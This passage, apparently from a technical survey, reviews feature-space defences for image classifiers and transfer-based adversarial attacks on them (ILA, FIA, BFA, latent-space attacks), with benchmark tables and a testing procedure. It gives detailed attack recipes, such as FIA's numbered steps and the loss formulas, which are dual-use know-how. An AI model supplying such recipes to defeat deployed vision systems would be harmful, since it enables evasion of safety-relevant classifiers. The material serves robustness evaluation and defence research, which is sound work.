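Channel suppression adds no robustness against AutoAttack beyond that of adversarial training, and may even reduce it. FSR adds about two points but lowers accuracy on clean images by a similar or larger amount. Its gain also depends on the training method. In Gonçalves and colleagues' tests, switching to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images, raised accuracy against AutoAttack by 2.7 points without any added module. Adding FSR to TRADES gained another 0.5. On CIFAR-100, FSR lowered the accuracy of a larger network with standard adversarial training from 23.7% to 22.3%.

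### Amplifying the harmful signal during training

In June 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues introduced A3 (activation amplification and attenuation), a module that scales activations down without deleting them. It can also run in reverse, and during training the reversed version provides an example of what the network should avoid.

A3 sits after the last block of a ResNet-18. It averages each channel over the image, multiplies the averages by a learned matrix and turns the results into a nearly binary mask $m$, with one value per channel. It then adds up the absolute activations in all channels, which gives $s_1$, and in the masked channels only, which gives $s_2$. From these it calculates

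$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}, \qquad S = f\,m + (1-f)(1-m),$$

$$z_{att} = z\,(1-S), \qquad z_{amp} = z\,(1+S).$$

Suppose the activations add up to 999, of which 99 are in masked channels. Then $f$ is $\ln 100/\ln 1000$, or two thirds. Attenuation mode reduces the masked channels to a third of their strength and the others to two thirds. Amplification mode increases the masked channels by two thirds and the others by one third. After training, the classifier uses only the attenuated activations.

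A3 adds two losses to ordinary adversarial training. The ranking loss applies whenever the attenuated activations of an attacked image give a larger classification error than the amplified ones. The contrastive loss pulls the attenuated logits of the clean and attacked images together and pushes the attenuated and amplified logits apart. The module adds 0.27 million parameters to the network's 11.17 million, while FSR adds 1.26 million.

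With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points against PGD-20, far more than the earlier modules did, but by only 3.0 points against AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also switched the module off after training, which separates its direct effect from that of the extra losses.

| Network | Clean images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without A3 | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
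| Trained with A3, amplifying | 84.16 | 50.38 | 45.92 |
| Trained with A3, switched off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, attenuating | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

Against AutoAttack, the network is 3.0 points more accurate than one trained with ordinary adversarial training, and 2.4 of those points remain when the module is off. Attenuation itself adds only 0.56 points, or 56 of the 10,000 test images. Even in amplification mode, which should make predictions worse, the network beats ordinary adversarial training by 1.6 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra losses during training, and a defender could remove the module afterwards and keep most of the gain.

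Against PGD-20, by contrast, 7.1 of the 9.5 points come from attenuation. With the module after the first block, A3 scored 52.12% against PGD-20 and 47.02% against AutoAttack. Moving the module to the last block also helped mainly against PGD-20, adding 6.5 points there and 0.3 against AutoAttack. This suggests that attenuation mostly makes PGD less effective, without making many more images safe.

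One possible reason is that PGD maximises the classification loss, which an attacker can increase by shrinking all the logits. This makes the classifier less confident without changing its answer. A3's scaling factor depends on the image, so PGD may waste some of its budget on changing that factor. One of the attacks in AutoAttack uses a loss that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the logits. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that A3 doesn't hide its gradients, because accuracy falls with more attack steps or a larger budget, and the query-only attack is weaker than those that use gradients. These checks rule out the crudest kind of gradient masking, but they don't explain the gap.

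A3 also improved accuracy against AutoAttack in other settings, by 2.3 points with TRADES, 3.4 for a larger network with standard adversarial training, and 1.8 for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. But A3 is sensitive to its design. With modules after both the third and fourth blocks, accuracy fell to 71.1% on clean images and 36.9% against AutoAttack, well below adversarial training alone.

### Correcting the image at test time

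Shi and colleagues' defence, Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification (SOAP), doesn't need adversarial training. The classifier learns a second task that requires no class labels and uses the same features. An attack that shifts those features to change the label will probably make the second task harder too. At test time, SOAP changes the pixels to make the second task easier again:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon_{pfy}}\big(\delta - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{aux}(x+\delta))\big).$$

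This update is PGD in reverse, where $L_{aux}$ is the loss on the second task, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\epsilon_{pfy}$ limits how much the purifier can change any pixel. On CIFAR-10, SOAP takes five steps of 4/255. The defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so SOAP tries several limits for each image and keeps the smallest that minimises the auxiliary loss.

For digits, the second task is to rebuild the image from the classifier's features. For photographs, Shi and colleagues tried two tasks: predicting how far the image had been rotated, and label consistency, where the classifier should give the same outputs for two altered copies of an image. The FM-Defense detector relies on the same idea as label consistency, but SOAP adjusts the pixels to make the outputs agree better instead of flagging the image.

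Shi and colleagues also report accuracy without the purification step, which again separates the two gains. All results are percentages, for label consistency on CIFAR-10 and reconstruction on MNIST.

| Test | Ordinary training | SOAP training only | SOAP with purification | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.54 | 86.36 | 84.07 | 74.23 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.00 | 0.15 | 51.42 | 42.11 |
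| MNIST, PGD | 0.00 | 27.54 | 84.92 | 93.22 |
| MNIST, FGSM from a substitute | 25.45 | 78.52 | 90.35 | 62.87 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the gain against PGD comes from purification. In the last row, which uses a small fully connected network, training accounts for 53 of the 65 points gained, probably because SOAP adds strong Gaussian noise to the digits during training. The attacker in that test trained a substitute model on 150 digits and variants of them, labelled by querying the victim, and computed the perturbation on the substitute. This is close to a transfer attack, and the classifier's tolerance to noise helped more against it than the purifier did.

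The comparison with adversarial training favours SOAP because PGD computes its perturbation for the classifier without accounting for purification, the main part of SOAP. The adversarially trained network has no such step, so it faces the attack at full strength. Its score of 42% is also low. Gonçalves and colleagues measured 49%, which would shrink SOAP's advantage to about two points.

Shi and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to fool the classifier while keeping the auxiliary loss low, and found that this didn't help. But that attacker doesn't compute gradients through the purification steps, so the test is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a fully adaptive attacker.

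### Averaging shifted copies inside the network

Lao and colleagues' defence needs no training at all. Stochastic resonance is a signal-processing technique that adds noise to a coarsely measured signal many times and averages the results, to recover detail finer than the measuring steps. Lao and colleagues use small shifts of the image instead of noise, and average the features:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{g_i}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big).$$

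The shift $g_i$ moves the image by a few whole pixels, $\phi$ is the network up to a chosen layer, and $A_{g_i}$ moves the resulting feature map back into place. With shifts of up to $d$ pixels in each direction, there are $(2d+1)^2$ copies, so $d=3$ gives 49. The rest of the network runs only once, on the averaged feature map. Tian and colleagues' detector also shifts the image, but it compares the classifier's outputs to detect an attack, whereas this method combines the features to weaken the attack.

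A clean image's features should line up across the copies once the shifts are undone. The attacker computed the perturbation for one exact position on the pixel grid, so its effects on the features should differ from copy to copy and partly cancel when averaged. If these effects were uncorrelated, averaging 49 copies would shrink them to a seventh of their size. But Lao and colleagues measured correlations ranging from 0.09 in the first layer of a vision transformer to 0.41 deeper in the network, using an attack that took the shifts into account. At the last layer's correlation of 0.36, the average would retain about 61% of the effects' size, assuming they are all equally large.

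On CIFAR-10, Lao and colleagues added the method to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.1% against PGD-20 and from 44.1% to 49.8% against AutoAttack, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. The network's weights stay the same, so the gain comes entirely from averaging. When the attacker knew every shift and computed gradients through all of them, accuracy against PGD-20 was 53.6%, which reduces the gain from 7.9 to 5.4 points. The 5.4-point gain is the fairer one to compare with FSR or A3, since gradient-based attacks automatically pass through those modules. Lao and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for the fully informed attacker, so the 5.7-point gain against AutoAttack may be too high.

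The method also works without adversarial training, but the classifier remains vulnerable. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaging 49 copies raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 from 8.5% to 21.2%. Averaging after the second group of layers gave the best result, 24.9%. Deeper features line up less well when the image moves.

The 49 copies added only 0.06 seconds per image on an older graphics card. Attacking the defence with full gradients raised the memory needed for one 224-by-224 image from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes. Lao and colleagues regard this as a defensive advantage, but it is a weak one, because an attacker can process the shifts in smaller groups and accept a longer running time.

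They also tested an attack that introduces random variation into the network's features. With a limit on how far it could change the image, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.1%. Stochastic resonance raised this to 12.4%, compared with 11.1% for a defence designed for that kind of attack. Stochastic resonance is much less effective here than against PGD. Neither attack was computed on a separate surrogate model.

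## How transfer attacks target features

Most of the tests described so far used attacks computed on the protected classifier itself. Testing whether a feature-space defence withstands transfer also requires attacks computed on a surrogate model. Many of the strongest of these disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features rather than only its output.

### Why attacks on the output overfit

I-FGSM overfits its surrogate because it pursues any change that raises the surrogate's loss, even one that exploits a quirk of that network's weights. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the single-step FGSM attack fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. I-FGSM takes ten smaller steps, which doubles the success rate on the surrogate but cuts it by a third on VGG-16.

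Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, attribute poor transfer to the features a classifier learns. Some features belong to the object in the picture, and most networks trained on the same task learn similar ones. Others are faint patterns that happen to help one network. An attack on the output doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so many of its changes to the image may affect patterns that the target network doesn't use.

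The attacker's budget limits how much the pixels can change, but perturbations of equal size can disturb an intermediate layer by very different amounts. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, use this to enlarge the disturbance without making the perturbation more visible. According to *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), attacks generally transfer better when they cause larger disturbances in these layers.

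In the FIA paper, Wang and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded most often when they targeted middle layers. They argue that early layers haven't yet formed features specific to a class, while late layers are too closely fitted to one network. A tester who attacks only the last layer may therefore underestimate the threat.

### Pushing features away from the clean image

Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), from 2018, adds two terms to the classification loss. If $F_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, the attacker maximises

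$$L(f(x'),y) + \lambda\sum_l \|F_l(x')-F_l(x)\| + \eta\,\|w * (x'-x)\|_1.$$

The second term pushes the features at every layer away from those of the clean image. The third convolves the perturbation with a small averaging filter $w$. Changes that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel in the average, so this term favours smooth perturbations.

A large distance doesn't guarantee that the features have moved in a harmful direction. Huang and colleagues therefore start from an existing adversarial example $x'$, made with an attack such as I-FGSM, and use its effect on one layer as a guide. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) looks for a second image $x''$ within the budget that maximises

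$$\big(F_l(x'')-F_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(F_l(x')-F_l(x)\big).$$

This dot product grows as the disturbance gets larger or aligns better with the guide. A variant, ILAF, weights size and alignment separately but needs more tuning.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 4/255, 20 steps of I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 surrogate reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 3.3% but left GoogLeNet, another standard network, at 58.6%. Replacing the last ten steps with ILA made the attack slightly weaker on the surrogate, whose accuracy rose to 7.6%, but much stronger on GoogLeNet, whose accuracy fell to 35.8%. ILA also improved TAP. An Inception-v4 network on ImageNet was 21.5% accurate against TAP alone and 16.3% accurate when ILA used TAP's output as its guide, although Huang and colleagues had to rebuild TAP because no code was available.

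An attacker can also choose the layer without querying a victim model. They run ILA on each layer in turn and, at every layer, measure the ratio of the disturbance it causes to that caused by the original attack. The latest layer at which this ratio peaked was usually the best or nearly the best to attack.

ILA still has a weakness, according to Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. It fixes the direction first and enlarges the disturbance afterwards, and during the second stage the disturbance inevitably drifts away from the guide. Their method, ILPD, does both at once. It shrinks the disturbance at the chosen layer before passing it to the rest of the surrogate, $R_l$:

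$$\max_{x'}\; L\Big(R_l\big(F_l(x)+\alpha\,(F_l(x')-F_l(x))\big),\,y\Big), \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the perturbation has to raise the loss with only a tenth of its effect on the features, so the attacker needs a disturbance that is both large and in a harmful direction.

### Weighting features by their importance

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) concentrates on the features that support the correct label in many versions of the image:

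1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and delete a random 30% of the pixels in each, or 10% when the victim is a defended model.
2. For each copy, calculate how the score of the true class responds to each feature in a middle layer.
3. Add up these gradients and scale the result to length 1, which gives the weights $w$.
4. Change the pixels, within the budget, to minimise $\sum w \odot F_l(x')$, using MI-FGSM.

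Features with positive weights support the true class, so the attack suppresses them. It strengthens those with negative weights, which count against the true class.

In an invented example, a surrogate recognises a bird using three features. The first responds to a beak and has an average gradient of 0.8. The second responds to a faint pattern that only this surrogate uses. Its gradient is 0.9 on the complete image, but its gradients on four masked copies are 0.9, −0.7, 0.6 and −0.8, which average to zero. The third responds to fur and has an average gradient of −0.6. The weights are therefore 0.8, 0 and −0.6. The surrogate's own score, however, uses the raw gradient of 0.9 for the second feature.

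| Image | Beak | Surrogate's pattern | Fur | Surrogate's score for "bird" | FIA's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Attack on the surrogate's pattern | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| FIA | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.8 |

The weighted sum is $0.8\times2.0+0\times3.0-0.6\times0.5=1.3$ for the clean image and $0.8\times0.5+0\times2.8-0.6\times2.0=-0.8$ after FIA. Both attacks move the features by a Euclidean distance of about 2.1 and do similar damage to the surrogate. The weighted sum would be the score of a victim that uses the beak and the fur in the same way but lacks the other feature. The first attack lowers that score by only 0.2, while FIA lowers it by 2.1.

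The experiments suggest that FIA's weights matter more than the decision to attack features. NRDM also attacks features, but it only maximises the distance between clean and adversarial features. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, NRDM fooled Inception-v3 on 73.6% of images, compared with 80.3% for MI-FGSM and 95.7% for FIA. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, NRDM beat MI-FGSM by 60.3% to 41.6%, but FIA reached 83.5%. In a separate test, weights averaged over masked copies of the image also did much better than raw gradients from the clean image.

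Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the distance a direction more simply in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation*. Hyperspectral images record many more bands of light than a colour photograph. The attack multiplies the clean features by a fixed factor before measuring the distance, so moving away from these enlarged values reduces the features linked to the true class. It weights each channel by its variance instead of by a gradient.

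### Later changes to the weights

A gradient can be a poor measure of a feature's importance. Suppose the score for "bird" rises steadily until the beak feature reaches 2 and then levels off. At a value of 3 the gradient is zero, although the feature has contributed a lot to the score. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), from 2022, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one and multiplying the average by the total change in the feature. Here the average is two thirds of the initial slope, and multiplying it by 3 gives the full contribution. Masking 30% of the pixels, as FIA does, might leave the feature above 2 in most copies, where the gradient is still zero.

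NAA's advantage depends on the networks involved. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and Wang, 2025) compared it with FIA. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA fooled the vision transformer PiT on 44.2% of images, compared with 37.4% for FIA. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, NAA did worse than FIA on all seven victims.

In July 2025, Luo and colleagues introduced SAFER, which changes the copies used to calculate FIA's weights. They argue that masking mostly disturbs an image's broad content, whereas convolutional networks also rely heavily on fine texture and edges. SAFER alters both. First it divides the image into 25 blocks and gives each a 10% chance of being replaced by a block from a picture of another class. Then it converts the result into a frequency spectrum, adds a randomly rotated copy of that spectrum at 0.4 times its strength,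 and converts the sum back into an image. The attack is otherwise the same as FIA.

By "semantic" features, Luo and colleagues mean low-frequency content, not attributes such as stroke thickness. In their ablation, MI-FGSM alone transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 on 41.8% of images. Weights based on block replacement raised this to 69.7%, weights based on spectrum mixing to 78.9%, and both together to 86.5%. FIA, which uses random masking, reached 83.3% in the main comparison, so block replacement and spectrum mixing outperformed it only when combined.

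The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), from 2024, takes its feature weights from images produced partway through an ordinary iterative attack on the surrogate. By then the attack has weakened the features the surrogate relies on most, so gradients at these images give more weight to the remaining features, which other networks may use. BFA also treats features that support the true class separately from those that count against it.

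Pixel2Feature (P2FA), from 2025, perturbs the important features directly in the feature map instead of relying on each small pixel step to change them. After several perturbations, it searches for pixels that reproduce the resulting features. Among attacks that change the objective, BFA did best in the 2026 benchmark and P2FA second best, so they are better current tests of a defence than TAP or the original ILA.

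### Three explanations of transfer

These methods assume that a surrogate and a victim share weaknesses. To explain why they might, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. Ordinary training does not discourage networks from using these patterns. Different networks trained on similar data learn many of the same ones, so a perturbation that changes them can fool all of the networks.

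Their main experiment trained a classifier on images that look mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to that class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set showed dogs labelled as ships and frogs labelled as trucks. A new network trained only on this set still classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The visible objects had almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. Accuracy was still about 44% in a stricter version where every class received the label of the next class.

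Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He designed perturbations to fool one network without transferring to others. A new network trained on those images with their false labels learned little that helped it classify ordinary images. So shared predictive patterns can explain why some perturbations transfer, but not every adversarial example exploits them. The FIA paper goes further and treats the imperceptible signals as specific to one model. This view fits Nakkiran's examples better than those of Ilyas and colleagues, whose explanation requires different networks to share the signals.

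A geometric explanation is that different networks have similar gradients. If the attacker takes a small step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by approximately

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_{victim}\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. Huang and colleagues found related evidence within ILA. They estimated the best direction for transfer with a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks, and compared it with an I-FGSM perturbation at each layer. The angle between them shrank in deeper layers. Using the better direction as ILA's guide also improved transfer, especially in early layers, where I-FGSM was furthest from it. However, the better guide came from the same networks that the experiment attacked, so some improvement was to be expected.

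Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another, although the networks' decision boundaries lined up well. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out. In a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would be some 20 times larger and still look nearly perpendicular. An attack that takes repeated steps may also follow the shared boundaries better than a single gradient does.

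The third explanation is that an adversarial image transfers better when the loss stays high in the area around it. If the loss is high only at a sharp peak, a slightly different network may have a low loss at the same point. On a broad plateau, small differences between the networks matter less. Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) searches for such a plateau by maximising the lowest loss within a small neighbourhood of the image. In the 2026 benchmark, MEF, a later attack based on flatness, had a success rate of 95.3% on VGG-16 and 68.4% on ViT, compared with 57.9% and 14.5% for MI-FGSM.

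Flatness alone does not explain some other results in the same benchmark. GNP, which penalises steep gradients to find flatter regions, reached only 16.9% on ViT, and RAP reached 23.8%. GRA, which averages gradients from nearby images without an explicit flatness objective, reached 46.3%. MEF also samples nearby images, so some of its success may come from averaging. Testing the flatness explanation properly would require measuring flatness while holding the averaging constant.

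### Perturbations that survive a changed image

Many of these attacks average over altered versions of the image or its features. Like STM's use of restyled copies, this favours perturbations that have a similar effect across the versions. FM-Defense, however, assumes that a perturbation's effect is erratic.

FIA does this indirectly. It masks only clean images, and only to choose the weights, so it never tests whether the finished perturbation survives masking. But it directs the perturbation at features that support the label even when 30% of the pixels are missing. If the morphs of an adversarial image depend on the same features, suppressing those features could leave the false label in place on many morphs. This would raise the image's resistance, and the detector might pass it.

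Attacks such as DeCoWA compute each step on transformed adversarial images, which directly favours perturbations that still work after the image changes. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) instead adds random noise to the surrogate's intermediate features while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation has to work as those features change. In the benchmark, this method raised MI-FGSM's success rate to 69.5% on VGG-16 and 26.1% on ViT. However, the changes are random noise in activations rather than semantic changes such as a different stroke thickness or facial expression.

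This is only an inference, because the papers on FIA and SAFER do not test FM-Defense. A perturbation that survives missing pixels may not survive a change to a latent code. The argument is more plausible for faces than for digits, because the face decoder is less likely to discard the perturbation.

A tester could check this by attacking FM-Defense's own digit and face classifiers with I-FGSM and FIA at the same budget, then comparing how often each attack's images still fool the classifier after the defence changes their features. Computing both attacks on the protected classifier would keep transfer between models from affecting the result. Decoding the unaltered codes as well would show how much of the defence's effect comes from reconstruction alone.

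### Attacks through a generator's latent space

An attacker can also use the kind of network on which many purifiers depend. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, published in March, search for adversarial images through the variational autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The attack encodes the clean image and then changes the latent codes $z$ instead of the pixels, minimising

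$$-\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(D(z))),y)\big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big(0,\,|D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $f$ the surrogate, $t$ a random resizing and cropping, and $n$ the number of pixel values. The first term rewards perturbations that fool the surrogate across different draws of $t$, as in expectation over transformation. The second penalises pixel changes above $\epsilon$. The attack takes 150 steps with four random transformations each, and every ten steps it smooths the change in the codes.

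The decoder tends to turn small changes in the codes into broad, smooth changes in the picture. Shaar and colleagues argue that different architectures respond more similarly to such changes than to fine noise. The table gives their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The typical pixel change is a root mean square, and it is approximate because it was calculated from their average image-quality scores.

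| Attack | Success on VGG-16 (%) | Success on ViT (%) | Typical pixel change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILPD | 88.2 | 46.1 | 14/255 | 4.9 |
| BFA | 93.7 | 49.5 | 11/255 | 2.2 |
| P2FA | 98.2 | 39.4 | 11/255 | 22.7 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 92.8 | 71.3 | 20/255 | 38.1 |

The gain on ViT is large, but the comparison isn't fair. A strict budget would keep the typical change to at most 16/255, but the Latent Transfer Attack only penalises larger changes, and its typical change is about 20/255. This rises to about 29/255 with VGG-16 as the surrogate, where the attack transfers best. The attack's success also stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as Shaar and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ from 4/255 to 32/255, so the penalty seems to have done little to restrain the attack. A fair test would enforce the budget on the final image and measure success again.

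Smooth perturbations could still be a problem for purifiers. With the DiffPure setting described earlier, a change of 16/255 shrinks to 0.11, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.46. At a single pixel, the noise hides the change. But if the same change covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, averaging over the patch reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.03, and the change is nearly four times as large. The diffusion model may then preserve the change as part of the picture, like a shadow or a slight shift in colour.

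A purifier that returns an image to the range of natural images has a similar problem, because it is not designed to remove a change that already falls within that range as its own model defines it. Shaar and colleagues report that their attack succeeded more often than the others against the purifiers they tested, though with the same loose budget.

However, their images did not look especially natural. Eight people took only 19% of them for originals, compared with 91.5% of clean photographs. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set, was 96.9, close to the 95.8 for GI-FGSM, a pixel-based attack. Encoding and decoding images without an attack gave 34.6. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that smooth changes are hard to separate from the picture's content over the explanation that a purifier already processes the attacked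 images as natural ones.

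## Testing against an attacker who does not know the defence

To test whether a feature-space defence withstands transfer attacks, a tester attacks it using only a surrogate model and no knowledge of the defence. The test is simple, but its results are easy to misread because a defended classifier can make many errors even without an attack, and the outcome depends heavily on the perturbation budget and the surrogate.

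### Running the test

A transfer test has five steps:

1. Run the clean images through the complete defence and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Compute the perturbations on the undefended surrogate, without querying the victim.
3. Save the attacked images in an ordinary format and load them again.
4. Classify them with the surrogate, with the victim alone, and with the victim behind its defence.
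5. Count the errors, keeping the images that the defence already got wrong in step 1 separate.

Step 3 matters because an attack program works with decimal pixel values, while an image file stores whole numbers. Wang and colleagues, who ran the 2026 benchmark, found several studies that skipped this step. They recommend PNG or JPEG, but JPEG compression removes part of the perturbation, so PNG is fairer to the attacker. In step 4, a high success rate on the surrogate confirms that the attack works, but only the result for the victim shows how well the defence works.

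The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table gives raw success rates, in per cent, for five attacks. FIA, P2FA and BFA are feature-level attacks, and OPS transforms the image.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| FIA | 41.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 | 58.4 | 12.1 |
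| P2FA | 43.9 | 66.3 | 32.2 | 79.5 | 22.2 |
| BFA | 44.6 | 78.0 | 33.0 | 79.7 | 26.0 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

With 1,000 images, each rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so the differences of less than a point between P2FA and BFA are too small to distinguish from sampling error. There also seem to be small misprints. FIA's scores on all 13 models average 41.0%, but the printed average is 38.6%. BFA's scores average 71.1%, but the printed average is 71.6%.

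### Errors that were there before the attack

BFA scores higher against adversarial training (44.6%) than against DiffPure (26.0%). But I-FGSM, which hardly transfers, scores 39.7% against adversarial training, and most of those errors are probably mistakes that the network also makes on clean photographs. BFA scores 4.9 points higher than I-FGSM against adversarial training and 72.1 points higher against HGD.

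I-FGSM's score is only a stand-in for the clean error rate, which the benchmark doesn't give, and it is a poor one for NRP. DSVA, an attack that trains a generator to produce perturbations, fooled NRP on 15.3% of images, compared with 42.3% for I-FGSM. An untargeted attack rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, so NRP's clean error rate can hardly be above 15.3%. Subtracting I-FGSM's score from BFA's would therefore understate the damage BFA does to NRP by at least 27 points.

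The same reasoning gives a ceiling for each of the other defences. ADA, another generator-based attack, scored 38.4% against adversarial training and 1.4% against HGD. For randomised smoothing and DiffPure, I-FGSM's own scores can serve. If $e$ is the clean error rate and $a$ the raw success rate, the attack overturns a share

$$s = \frac{a-e}{1-e}$$

of the answers that were right before. Using a ceiling for $e$ makes $s$ a minimum.

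| Minimum share of right answers overturned (%) | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling used for clean errors | 38.4 | 1.4 | 26.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| FIA | 4 | 18 | 2 | 51 | 4 |
| P2FA | 9 | 66 | 8 | 76 | 15 |
| BFA | 10 | 78 | 9 | 76 | 19 |
| OPS | 37 | 98 | 59 | 91 | 88 |

These figures measure the attack's effect. Someone choosing a defence also needs the raw accuracy under attack, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. Under BFA, DiffPure classifies 74.0% of the images correctly, compared with 55.4% for the adversarially trained network. Under OPS, the adversarially trained network does better, at 39.1% compared with 11.1% for DiffPure.

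*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, does report clean errors. It tests eight purifiers, one at a time, in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, using photographs that the network classifies correctly without a purifier. In one test, the attacker runs PGD directly on the ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 and ignores the purifier. The attacker has the same knowledge as in the FM-Defense experiments, although this isn't a transfer attack.

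When DiffPure purified the images first, the network misclassified 4.8% of the clean photographs and 6.0% of the attacked ones, so the attack added about one percentage point. With a simple filter that averages neighbouring pixels, the rates were 13.0% and 31.4%. The paper reports an average success rate of 25.7% for PGD, but this includes the 100% for the network without a purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 16.5%, and about 7 points of that are errors that the purifiers cause on clean images.

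The benchmark's evaluation settings don't specify the classifiers behind HGD, NRP and DiffPure, so readers can't compare each defended classifier with the same classifier undefended. This matters for NRP because its best results in 2020 came from placing it in front of an adversarially trained network. Its poor results in this benchmark may partly reflect a weaker classifier.

### Feature-level attacks and feature-space defences

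HGD and NRP are both trained by comparing a classifier's features on clean and attacked images, and both do badly against BFA. This may be because attacks on features are especially good at defeating defences that rely on features. To check this, a tester can compare BFA with attacks that have no feature objective but are equally strong against undefended classifiers.

Two attacks in the benchmark, SIA and STM, are good matches. SIA splits the image into blocks and transforms each one differently, and STM uses restyled copies of the image. The table also includes MI-FGSM and TIM, which smooths the gradient before each step. The first column of figures is an average over the seven undefended victim models.

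| Attack | Undefended victims | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 80.7 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 26.0 |
| SIA | 81.0 | 79.5 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| STM | 79.3 | 82.7 | 79.3 | 43.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| TIM | 31.1 | 25.4 | 56.6 | 32.3 |

SIA and BFA have nearly the same results, except that BFA leads by five points against NRP. STM does slightly better than BFA against HGD and equally well against NRP. So HGD and NRP do badly against strong transfer attacks in general, and attacking features adds at most a small advantage. A tester who used only feature-level attacks would miss the worst result for every defence in the benchmark.

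For DiffPure, however, an attack's success against undefended classifiers is a poor guide to its success against the defence. TIM is slightly weaker than MI-FGSM against the undefended classifiers, but it fools DiffPure more than twice as often as MI-FGSM and more often than BFA. This fits the earlier argument that smooth changes survive added noise better than fine ones. Tests of a purifier that adds and then removes noise therefore need to include a smooth perturbation, even one from an attack that seems weak against other targets.

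Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them. BFA changes the objective and OPS changes the images on which the attacker computes gradients, so one attack could use both. The benchmark leaves out such combinations, so its scores may understate what an attacker with a ResNet-50 can do.

### What a budget of 16/255 measures

*Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that the usual perturbation budget of 16/255 exaggerates transfer. A change that large may damage the image's content, which would make many networks fail even if they shared no weakness. The paper's main test therefore uses 4/255. It attacks three ordinary networks (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The test uses 500 photographs that every network in the comparison classifies correctly, so the success rates need no correction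 for errors on clean images.

| Attack | Surrogate, 4/255 | Victims, 16/255 | Victims, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| P2FA | 94.2 | 30.2 | 5.5 |
| BFA | 99.8 | 51.4 | 6.9 |
| MEF | 100.0 | 49.4 | 8.6 |
| OPS | 96.4 | 71.9 | 14.3 |

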